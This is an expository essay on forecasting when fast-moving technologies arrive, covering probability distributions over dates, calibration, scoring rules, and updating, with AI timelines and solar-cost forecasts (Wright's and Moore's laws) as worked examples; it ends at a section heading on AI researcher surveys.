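# Calibrating forecasts of when a fast-moving technology will arrive

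## What a calibrated forecast of a date is

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost and how widely people will use it. A forecaster can pick a year and ask how advanced the technology will be by then, or pick a level of performance and ask when the technology will reach it. Planners often want to know the year. An energy ministry choosing which power stations to build needs to estimate when solar power will cost less than gas, and a student starting a doctorate needs to estimate whether their research problem will still be unsolved when they finish.

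Such dates are hardest to forecast when the technology moves fast, there is little data and experts disagree by decades. Artificial intelligence is the leading current example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, forecasts the full automation of remote work in 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares these two views in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under this kind of disagreement.

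Amodei and Erdil forecast dates nearly twenty years apart, but for slightly different things. The *threshold* is the level of capability or impact whose arrival a forecaster tries to date. Amodei's threshold concerns what AI systems can do, while Erdil's may also depend on how quickly firms put them to work. Two dates are comparable only if their thresholds match, and a good part of the public debate over dates ignores this. Ord adds that even one person's definition tends to be so vague that the person might struggle to say afterward which year it was met. This vagueness matters little for planning a decade ahead, but it is a problem for checking the forecast, which requires a rule, written beforehand, for deciding whether and when the technology crossed the threshold.

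### A distribution over dates

In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a technology will reach a threshold. People usually state it as a single year, but it should be a probability distribution. The forecaster assigns a probability to each future year, and the sum of the probabilities up to and including a given year is the chance that the technology arrives by the end of that year.

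A forecaster can summarize this curve in several ways. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The *modal date* is the most likely year. The *80% interval* runs from the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival to the date with a 90% chance. These summaries can differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to Ord's Forethought essay, the mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone told only "2028" will plan differently from someone told "2030, but quite possibly after 2050", even though both summaries describe the same forecast.

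The running total of probability need not reach 100%, because a technology may never cross its threshold. The approach could fail, governments could forbid it, or civilisation could collapse first. If a forecaster puts 20% on "never", the total never exceeds 80%. There is still a median date, but 62.5% of the probability of arrival (50 out of 80) has accumulated by then, and the 80% interval has no upper end. If "never" gets more than 50%, there is no median date either. The average date has no finite value once "never" gets any probability, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians. Some forecasters give a median that assumes the technology will eventually arrive, and a reader who misses that condition will think they expect it sooner than they do.

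Kokotajlo's distribution is skewed to the right, with an early peak and a long tail of late years. Most others have the same shape, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that arrival dates have a hard minimum, because a technology that is absent today cannot have arrived two years ago, but it could arrive forty years late. Many waiting times also follow distributions with this shape. If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it does, the waiting time is exponential, and the next year is always the most likely. If the waiting time is a product of several uncertain factors, such as the amount of work left and the time each unit of work takes, the errors multiply and the waiting time is roughly lognormal.

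Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone's central estimate is eight years, and they see a 10% chance in each direction of being wrong by more than a factor of three. Under a lognormal distribution, the median is the start of 2034 and the 80% interval runs from the autumn of 2028 to the start of 2050, about five years before the median and sixteen years after it. The mode is in late 2029, with only about a 20% chance of arrival by then, and the mean is in the middle of 2037. Lewis warns that a hard minimum does not guarantee skew. Height can't be negative, for example, but heights within one sex are still close to symmetric. The minimum matters when the uncertainty is large compared with the distance from the central estimate to the minimum, as it usually is with the date of an unprecedented technology.

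### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast in the form of a distribution isn't simply right or wrong, so statisticians who work on weather forecasts judge such forecasts by their *calibration* and *sharpness*. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as well calibrated if events to which it assigns probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and one can measure it before any outcome is known, for instance by the width of the 80% intervals.

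Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated this with simulated forecasters. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then drew an outcome scattered around it. The ideal forecaster knew the current state, while the "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both were calibrated, with the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals catching the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster's. Similarly, a technology forecaster who answers every question with "somewhere between five and sixty years" may be perfectly calibrated, but a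 planner can do very little with that answer. The paper therefore proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

To check forecasts of quantities such as dates, an evaluator can record how much probability each past forecast placed before the date the event happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. If they cluster at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the distributions were too wide. If they lean toward one end, the forecasts were consistently too early or too late. Faulty forecasts can still pass this check. In one invented example, a forecaster gave each task at random to one of three students, who each made a different kind of error, and the errors cancelled out so that the probabilities looked evenly spread.

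Checking calibration takes a large number of forecasts. In their real-world example, Gneiting and colleagues compared methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, and they had 5,136 forecasts to check from seven months of 2003. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people at most cognitive work, will arrive once or not at all. The central difficulty of the subject is that someone forecasting its arrival has at most one arrival date to check against. An arrival outside the forecaster's 80% interval would prove little about calibration, because one outcome in five should fall outside, and an arrival inside it would prove even less.

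Even twenty cases may not reveal that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for twenty independent technologies, but each interval has only a 60% chance of containing the actual arrival date, there is still a one in four chance that fourteen or more of them will contain it. A well-calibrated forecaster could easily get fourteen too.

People who want to judge a timeline before the arrival therefore use substitutes. One is the *milestone*, an earlier, checkable step toward the threshold. For example, a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 should be willing to say what AI will be able to do by 2027. Milestones resolve soon, but a forecaster can be right about all of them and still be wrong about how far the last one is from the threshold. Milestones also tend to depend on the same few trends, so ten reached early may provide only one or two independent pieces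 of evidence.

Another substitute is back-testing, in which an analyst applies the method that produced the date to a past technology, using only the data available at the time, and checks how accurate it would have been. Repeating this can supply the long series that a single technology lacks, provided the analyst chooses past technologies because they resemble the present one, not because of the answer they give.

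When there is no better evidence, a forecaster can be judged by their record on other questions. Nearly all of those questions closed within months or a few years, and skill at them may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead. Short records also make overconfident forecasters look better than they are. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90%, and a forecaster who knows no more than the crowd but says 99% each time. Nine of the ten events happen. On those nine, the forecaster was closer to the outcome than the crowd was, and seems to have foreseen where opinion was heading. The one failure outweighs the nine successes, but only a proper scoring rule reveals this.

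### Scoring a forecast

The usual method for timelines is the *logarithmic score*. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it, and the forecasting textbook page *Scoring Rules* gives it in its simplest form: the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better. Certainty about the right answer earns zero, and everything else earns a negative number. (Some statisticians, Gneiting and colleagues among them, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty.)

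Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict at the start of 2026 when a technology will arrive. A puts 90% on 2026–2030 and 10% on 2031–2080. B puts 20% on the first period and 80% on the second. Both spread the probability evenly within each period, so A gives 18% to each of the first five years and 0.2% to each of the next fifty, while B gives 4% and 1.6%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each year, 2026–2030 | 18% | 4% |
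| Probability for each year, 2031–2080 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Score if arrival comes in 2029 | −1.71 | −3.22 |
| Score if arrival comes in 2040 | −6.21 | −4.14 |

A scores about 1.5 points better than B if the technology arrives by 2030 and about 2.1 points worse if it arrives later. A's sharper forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance of arrival by 2030 exceeds roughly 58%.

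The score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting exactly what he or she believes. A expects −2.16 from reporting A's own numbers and −3.31 from reporting B's more cautious ones. B expects −3.95 from reporting B's own numbers and −5.31 from reporting A's. The Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question uses the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, the public tournament Good Judgment Open scores its forecasters with the Brier score, while the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

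The logarithmic score is awkward for dates because it ignores how far off a forecast was and has no lower limit. It depends only on the probability given to the year of arrival, so A gets −6.21 for an arrival in 2031, one year after the favoured period, and the same score for an arrival in 2080. Neither A nor B gave any probability to the years after 2080 or to "never", so both score minus infinity if the technology has not arrived by then. Gneiting and colleagues note the score's lack of robustness and describe an alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the cumulative probability up to each date. It is measured in the units of the forecast, here years, and penalises a near miss less than a distant one. A forecaster who expects to be judged by the logarithmic score can more simply avoid a score of minus infinity by giving every possible outcome some probability.

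### When nothing happens

Usually, the only new evidence a forecaster gets about an arrival date is that the technology has not arrived yet. This evidence has a definite effect on the forecast.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone gives a 20% chance that the technology will arrive by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they have to remove the 20% assigned to 2026 and 2027 and scale the remaining 80% up to 100%. Of that 80%, 30 percentage points lie between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. The chance by the end of 2040 falls from 80% to 60/80, or 75%.

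The median moves as well. Half of the remaining 80 points is 40, so the new median is the date when the original running total, 20% at the end of 2027, reaches 60%. If the 30 points between 2030 and 2040 are spread evenly, that date is a third of the way through the decade, around the end of 2033, or somewhat sooner if the early years hold more than their share. In two years the median has moved three years later, so it was five years away at the start of 2026 and is now six years away. This shift follows arithmetically from the original forecast, though an outsider could easily mistake it for a forecaster making excuses.

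How fast the median slips depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that the technology arrives in the next short stretch of time if it hasn't arrived already. With a constant hazard, the median stays the same distance ahead, so its date moves back one year per year. With a rising hazard, it moves back more slowly. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* (2022), a technical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of India's nuclear arsenal, then at an estimated 160 warheads. India must pass through every number in between to reach 200, so the chance of crossing 200 in any given month grows as the count climbs. With a falling hazard, the median moves back by more than a year per year. The forecaster above has a falling hazard after 2030. It is about 14% a year from 2028 to 2030 and about 9% a year in the following decade. This pattern is typical of someone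 torn between a theory that the technology is close and a theory that it is far off, because each year without arrival is evidence against the first theory.

The post's main lesson is that the effect of passing time on a forecast depends on the form of the question. If the question is whether something will happen *by* a date, the probability should fall steadily as long as nothing happens, because less time remains. In mid-2022 Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy would meet for peace talks before 2023. Under a constant hazard, three months with no meeting and no other news should have lowered that to about 11%. If the question is whether something will happen *on* a date, as with a scheduled election, the passage of time alone should not change the probability. An old timeline therefore needs conditioning on the event not having happened since its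 publication before anyone compares it with a new one. A forecaster who said 50% by 2030 at the start of 2026, and repeats 50% at the end of 2027, now expects faster progress than before.

There may be good reason for that, because a year that passes without arrival also brings other news. Suppose the forecaster sees three possible situations at the end of 2027: a 20% chance that the technology has arrived, a 40% chance that it has not but progress has been quick, and a 40% chance that it has not and progress has been slow. The forecaster would put arrival by 2030 at 50% after quick progress and at 25% after slow progress. These figures imply a 50% forecast today, so two years of quick progress without arrival would only keep the forecast at 50%.

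### Which changes of mind are suspect

The three situations in that example obey a constraint. Weight the later probabilities by the chance of each situation and add them up: 0.2 × 100%, plus 0.4 × 50%, plus 0.4 × 25%, makes 50%, which is where the forecaster started. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this law in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any claim H and any observation E that may or may not turn up,

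P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year, on average, should be more confident now. If they think new evidence will probably raise their probability slightly, they must also see a small chance that it will lower it substantially. If rapid progress would count in favour of early arrival, slow progress must count against it, so a forecaster cannot consistently treat both as evidence for early arrival.

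The law constrains only the average of the possible next forecasts, so a sound forecast can still drift in a predictable direction. Lewis argues that this happens often, in reply to a Facebook remark in which Yudkowsky mocked forecasters for updating slowly in predictable directions when a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. A forecaster who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63%, bad news would cut it to 54%, and good news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%, but the forecast is more likely to rise than fall. A forecast that a technology will arrive by a fixed date follows the reverse pattern, falling slightly in most months with a small chance of jumping to 100%.

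The law does not apply to median dates. In the first version of the example, where the only news is whether the technology has arrived, there is a 20% chance that the date turns out to be in 2026 or 2027 and an 80% chance that the median moves to about the end of 2033. The average of these falls in the second half of 2032, well after today's median at the end of 2030, so a forecaster can expect the median to move later without being inconsistent. A sound forecast can also move earlier repeatedly. Lewis points out that when the distribution has a long right-hand tail, new information will usually move its average earlier, towards the old mode, and occasionally move it much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists medians for Kokotajlo that fell from perhaps 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022. Sound forecasting and slow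 updating could each produce such a fall, and Lewis thinks that only a record over many questions can distinguish them.

One test of a forecaster's beliefs requires no knowledge of the facts behind them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures the movement of a probability by summing its squared changes, and the uncertainty at any moment by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The running example passes this test. With a 20% chance of a jump from 50% to 100% and an 80% chance of a drop to 37.5%, the expected movement is 0.0625, and uncertainty falls on average by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. A forecaster whose probability swings back and forth without becoming any surer fails. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than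 a 5% chance of showing a total movement above 2.69.

Between 2011 and 2014, more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. By this test, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, so on average they changed their minds too much. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that the test cannot work for a person who reports only an expected value. Without knowing how wide the underlying distribution is, nobody can say whether a given swing is large, so any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster. A published series of single dates has the same problem or a worse one. Forecasters can let others check their updating by publishing the chance of arrival by a few fixed dates and keeping those dates the same in every revision.

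### Risk, uncertainty and the refusal to give a number

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster has a distribution to report, and there is an old objection to that. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used the word *risk* only for cases in which one can work out the odds, as with dice, or observe them over many similar cases, as with house fires. He used *uncertainty* for cases too unlike others to group with them, which people now call Knightian or deep uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that some matters have no calculable probability, and his examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. The arrival of AGI seems to be another such matter.

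One argument against giving a single distribution is that it hides how much evidence supports the forecast. A probability of 50% could be based on ten thousand coin tosses or on a guess, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which. A timeline to the nearest year also implies knowledge that nobody has, since a slightly different and equally defensible model would move it by a decade. On this view, a forecaster should keep a set of distributions instead. Someone who finds A and B equally credible should say that the chance of arrival by 2030 is somewhere between 20% and 90%, rather than average them into one wide forecast. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an *imprecise probability*.

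Acting on a range of probabilities requires a new rule. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its expected result under the distribution in the set that makes it look worst, then choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose that an unprepared arrival by 2030 would cause a loss of 10 units, and that a programme costing 3 units would prevent the whole loss. Without the programme, the expected loss is 2 on B's numbers and 9 on A's. With it, the loss is 3 on both, so the rule favours the programme. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at the RAND Corporation in 2003, relies less on a formula. Analysts run a proposed plan through many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and amend it until it does tolerably well in most of them. They use probabilities late, if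 at all, to judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

The standard reply is that choosing an action implies a probability even if nobody states one. Someone who pays $3 to avoid a $10 loss acts as if the chance of that loss were at least 30%, and someone who declines acts as if it were at most 30%. Leonard Savage set out the full argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showing that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected value under a single probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg answered in 1961 that sensible people violate these conditions. When offered bets on an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".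 No single probability of drawing black is consistent with both preferences.

People still disagree about whether that is good sense or a mistake. I think the strongest argument that it is a mistake is one Adam Elga published in 2010, which applies directly to A and B.

Suppose one bet pays 15 if the technology arrives by 2030 and loses 10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But someone who puts the probability of arrival between 20% and 90%, and judges each bet by its worst case in that range, would turn down both if offered them one at a time, because the expected loss is 5 on the first (at 20%) and 7.5 on the second (at 90%).

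The reply proves less than its supporters sometimes claim. Funding the programme shows only that the funder acts as if the chance of arrival by 2030 were above 30%. It doesn't show whether the funder would put that chance at 35% or 85%, or what chance they would give for 2040. For many decisions, the whole credible range lies on one side of the threshold, so the dispute makes no practical difference. It does make a difference for A and B, who fall on opposite sides. Ord calls the dates deeply uncertain, but in the Forethought essay he still states his own distribution, which is very wide, and plans across all of it. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient date in the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

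The logarithmic score needs one probability for what happened, so it also can't be applied if a forecaster refuses to be more precise than "between 20% and 90%". This is a particular problem for this subject, because there is only one arrival to learn from, and such refusals would keep the field from learning from milestones and track records as well.

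## Solar power: a technology whose forecasts could be scored

Solar power is one of the few technologies with both a long history of forecasts and a long history of outcomes to compare them with. In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity (the power it delivers in full sunlight), or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price was $0.82. These prices come from *How predictable is technological progress?*, in which Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the cost histories of solar panels and 52 other technologies to work out how far off a cost forecast is likely to be.

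### How the projections compared with what happened

Much advice on climate policy comes from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams with the actual fall in the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, compared with an actual fall of 80%. The teams reported these projections in 2014, partway through the decade.

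One cause was the limits that modellers built in. If building more solar makes it cheaper, a model with no limits will project implausibly fast growth, so modellers capped the rate of construction and set "floor costs" that the price could never fall below. Real costs have since fallen through several of these floors. Each limit had a rationale, but they all pushed the projections in the same direction. There may also be a social cause. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggests that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast a fall as large as the one that happened, 80% in ten years.

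Projections of how much solar capacity the world would build were also too low. The best-known are in the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes a chart by his colleague Auke Hoekstra of one of the agency's scenarios in successive editions. In each edition, the agency projected that yearly installations would stay roughly at their latest level, but they kept growing. A later study of every edition from 1993 to 2022 found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those of solar far too low, according to the trade outlet pv magazine. The agency was therefore good at forecasting quantities that change slowly.

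Commercial forecasters did little better. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts (GW) a year through 2024. Two years later, PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reported that annual installations had already reached about 135 GW.

In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW, bringing the total to about 2.8 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts), according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. The agency again projects flat annual additions. In October 2025 it lowered its forecast for 2025 to 2030 to about 3.6 TW of additions, an average of 600 GW a year, as reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The *World Energy Outlook* for 2025 projects average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario, according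 to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. These projections could still be right despite the agency's past errors, because growth has to slow at some point and the agency cites slowdowns in China and the United States.

People who extended the trend in construction made the opposite mistake. In an aside, Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate. Today's 2.8 TW would produce about 4.9 petawatt-hours a year at the output per panel that an IEA scenario assumes for 2050. That is about 6% of the world's useful energy, which Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), implies is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year. Adding 600 GW a year would raise the share to about 9% by the end of 2027. Farmer and Lafond had warned that they had no good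 error estimates for production, and that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

There are two common rules for extending a cost trend. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed the older one in 1936, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) recount in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. If Q is the total number of units ever made,

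cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b),

where c₀ is the cost when the total was Q₀. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.32 it cuts the cost by 20%.

*Moore's law* is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Its general form is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces.

Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, while under Moore's law they fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because the doublings then come at regular intervals. Way and colleagues estimate that solar energy grew by 44% a year over thirty years while its cost fell by around 10% a year. At that rate production doubled every 1.9 years, so costs fell by about 18% per doubling. If growth in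 cumulative production slowed to 10% a year, a doubling would take more than seven years. Costs would then fall by less than 3% a year under Wright's law, but still by 10% under Moore's.

Both rules have done about equally well in back-tests, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. Someone who wants a date from Wright's law must also forecast production, which the IEA got wrong. Wagenvoort tried to forecast it with probabilities, using 120 histories of technologies spreading through their markets. His median for solar is about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. A forecaster who needs only a date can get one from Moore's law using just the price history.

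### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law and add noise. They work with the logarithm of cost, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, and treat it as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + a random shock.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage pushes up the price of panels, the forecast starts from the new, higher price. A straight line fitted to past data would instead predict a return to the old trend.

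To forecast τ years ahead, they take the current log cost and add τ times the estimated drift. If the drift comes from m yearly changes, and the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks piling up, and would be there even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second comes from having estimated the drift from a limited record, since a small error in the yearly rate grows into a large one over many years. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and beyond that point the error in the drift matters more. (The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This is a small correction for long records, but it doubles the figure when m is 5.)

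They then tested the formula on the 53 technologies, which ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they used only the previous six years of data (five yearly changes) to forecast up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool the results.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks tend to come in runs, with a good year often following a good year. A version with correlated shocks fitted well when the researchers set the correlation parameter to 0.63, but they chose that value to match the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25, and the researchers concede that a single value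 for all technologies is probably wrong. The test therefore supports the formula's account of how errors grow with the horizon more strongly than its estimate of their size. At horizons beyond eleven years, there was also some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

### From a cost to a date

The same equations give a distribution over dates. Suppose that in 2013 someone wanted to know when panels would cost $0.30 per watt, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to estimate a drift of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15 for solar. The log price has to fall by ln(0.82/0.30), or about 1.01, which takes ten years at that drift. The median date is therefore 2023.

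The chance that the price is at or below the target after τ years is

Φ((0.10τ − 1.01) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the typical error at that horizon. If the forecaster knows the drift exactly, s is 0.15 × √τ. If not, it is 0.15 × √(τ + τ²/33). Finding the values of τ that make this chance 10% and 90% gives the 80% interval.

| Assumptions | 10% chance, years after 2013 | 50% chance | 90% chance |
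|---|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly | 5.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Drift estimated from 33 yearly changes | 5.3 | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| The same, with correlated shocks | 4.4 | 10.1 | 29.8 |
| Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | 3.9 | 10.1 | never |

The median is the same in every row, but the late end of the interval moves from 2031 to about 2043 as the assumptions become more realistic. Farmer and Lafond used the version with correlated shocks for solar, and it produces their 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With a known drift and independent shocks, that chance would be 0.3%.

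In the last row, the record is so short that the errors follow a Student *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The chance that the underlying trend isn't downward is slightly more than 10%, so the probability of hitting the target never reaches 90%. Anyone forecasting from a few years of data has the same problem, even if the trend looks steady. That includes people who extrapolate from recent measurements of AI systems to predict a date.

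The calculation gives the chance that the price is below the target in a given year. The price could first reach the target in an earlier year and then rise above it again, so the rule for resolving the forecast should specify whether that earlier year counts. If panel prices had fallen from 2013 at the 15% a year that Way and colleagues report for whole solar installations, they would have reached $0.30 in about six years, near the early end of all four ranges.

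### Experts compared with models

The usual alternative to extending a trend is *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs with probabilities. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They compared costs in 2019 with experts' forecasts and with forecasts from four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, using data up to various past years.

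Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should miss one outcome in ten. CMCC, the climate institute where one of the researchers works, reports in its summary *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer to the outcome for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which looks like the same overconfidence.

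Both approaches were still too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. The comparison is weaker evidence about forecasting in general because one shift in policy could make all the forecasts wrong together, and because none looked more than ten years ahead. The researchers also warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

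Overestimating future costs can make a forecast date far too late. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks, in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050, but they reached that price in 2024.

Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), with error estimates of the kind Farmer and Lafond derived. In back-tests on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. The team then forecast costs to 2050 under three construction scenarios. If the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, their 95% interval for solar electricity in that year runs from roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. They put the chance that this fast transition costs less than continuing with fossil fuels at about 80%.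 Only a few years of outcomes are available to test these forecasts. If construction follows none of the three scenarios, anyone checking the forecasts has to rerun the model with the actual construction figures before judging it.

### What the method needs

The most obvious requirement is a long price series, which a new technology doesn't have. The intervals for electrolysers were much wider than those for solar because electrolysers have a short, erratic price history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that can be used without a long series. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs customising, which they can judge better than cost, and researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A short series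 also makes it hard to choose between models. For electrolysers, *The structure of technological learning* found that equally defensible models gave quite different projections from the same learning rate.

The measure also has to mean the same thing over the whole period. The price of a watt of panel capacity comes close to meeting this requirement, while the price of a television doesn't, because televisions have improved so much. But the cost of solar *electricity* also depends on installation, sunshine, interest rates and eventually storage, and Farmer and Lafond limited their forecast to panels because they lacked consistent data on these other factors.

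Forecasting a date also requires a target price. Lowering the target in the example above from $0.30 to $0.20 would move the median date four years later. An energy ministry usually cares about when solar will become cheaper than an alternative, whose price may also change. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and on average got no cheaper. Solar had an even chance of overtaking it by 2024, and making the competitor's price more volatile widened the range of dates without changing the median.

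A trend may still end for reasons that don't appear in the price history. Gambhir (2021) lists shortages of materials and physical limits on efficiency among the possible causes. The back-tests include some past breaks of this kind, so the error estimates partly allow for them, but only as often as they occurred in the technologies tested.

### The selection objection

The most serious objection is that the method looks accurate because it has been tested on technologies whose costs fell. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. A forecaster who expected the method to be as accurate for any promising invention as it was in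 the back-tests would therefore be overconfident.

The filter also involved some hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond applied it to each technology's full history, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. It could remove a technology that improved for six years and then stalled, even though forecasts for that technology would have had some of the worst errors. They repeated the analysis on random halves of the data and got much the same error curve, but both halves came from technologies that had already passed the filter.

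I think the objection has limited force for solar in 2013. The estimated drift over 33 yearly changes was nearly four standard errors below zero, so solar would have passed the filter without knowledge of what came later. It would have narrowly failed with the same drift and volatility but only five yearly changes.

The objection applies more strongly to the lesson people often draw from solar, that experts underestimate technology. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Moving forecasts of cheap nuclear power earlier, to correct for experts' supposed pessimism, would have made them less accurate.

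## Surveys of AI researchers: how the wording of a question moves the date

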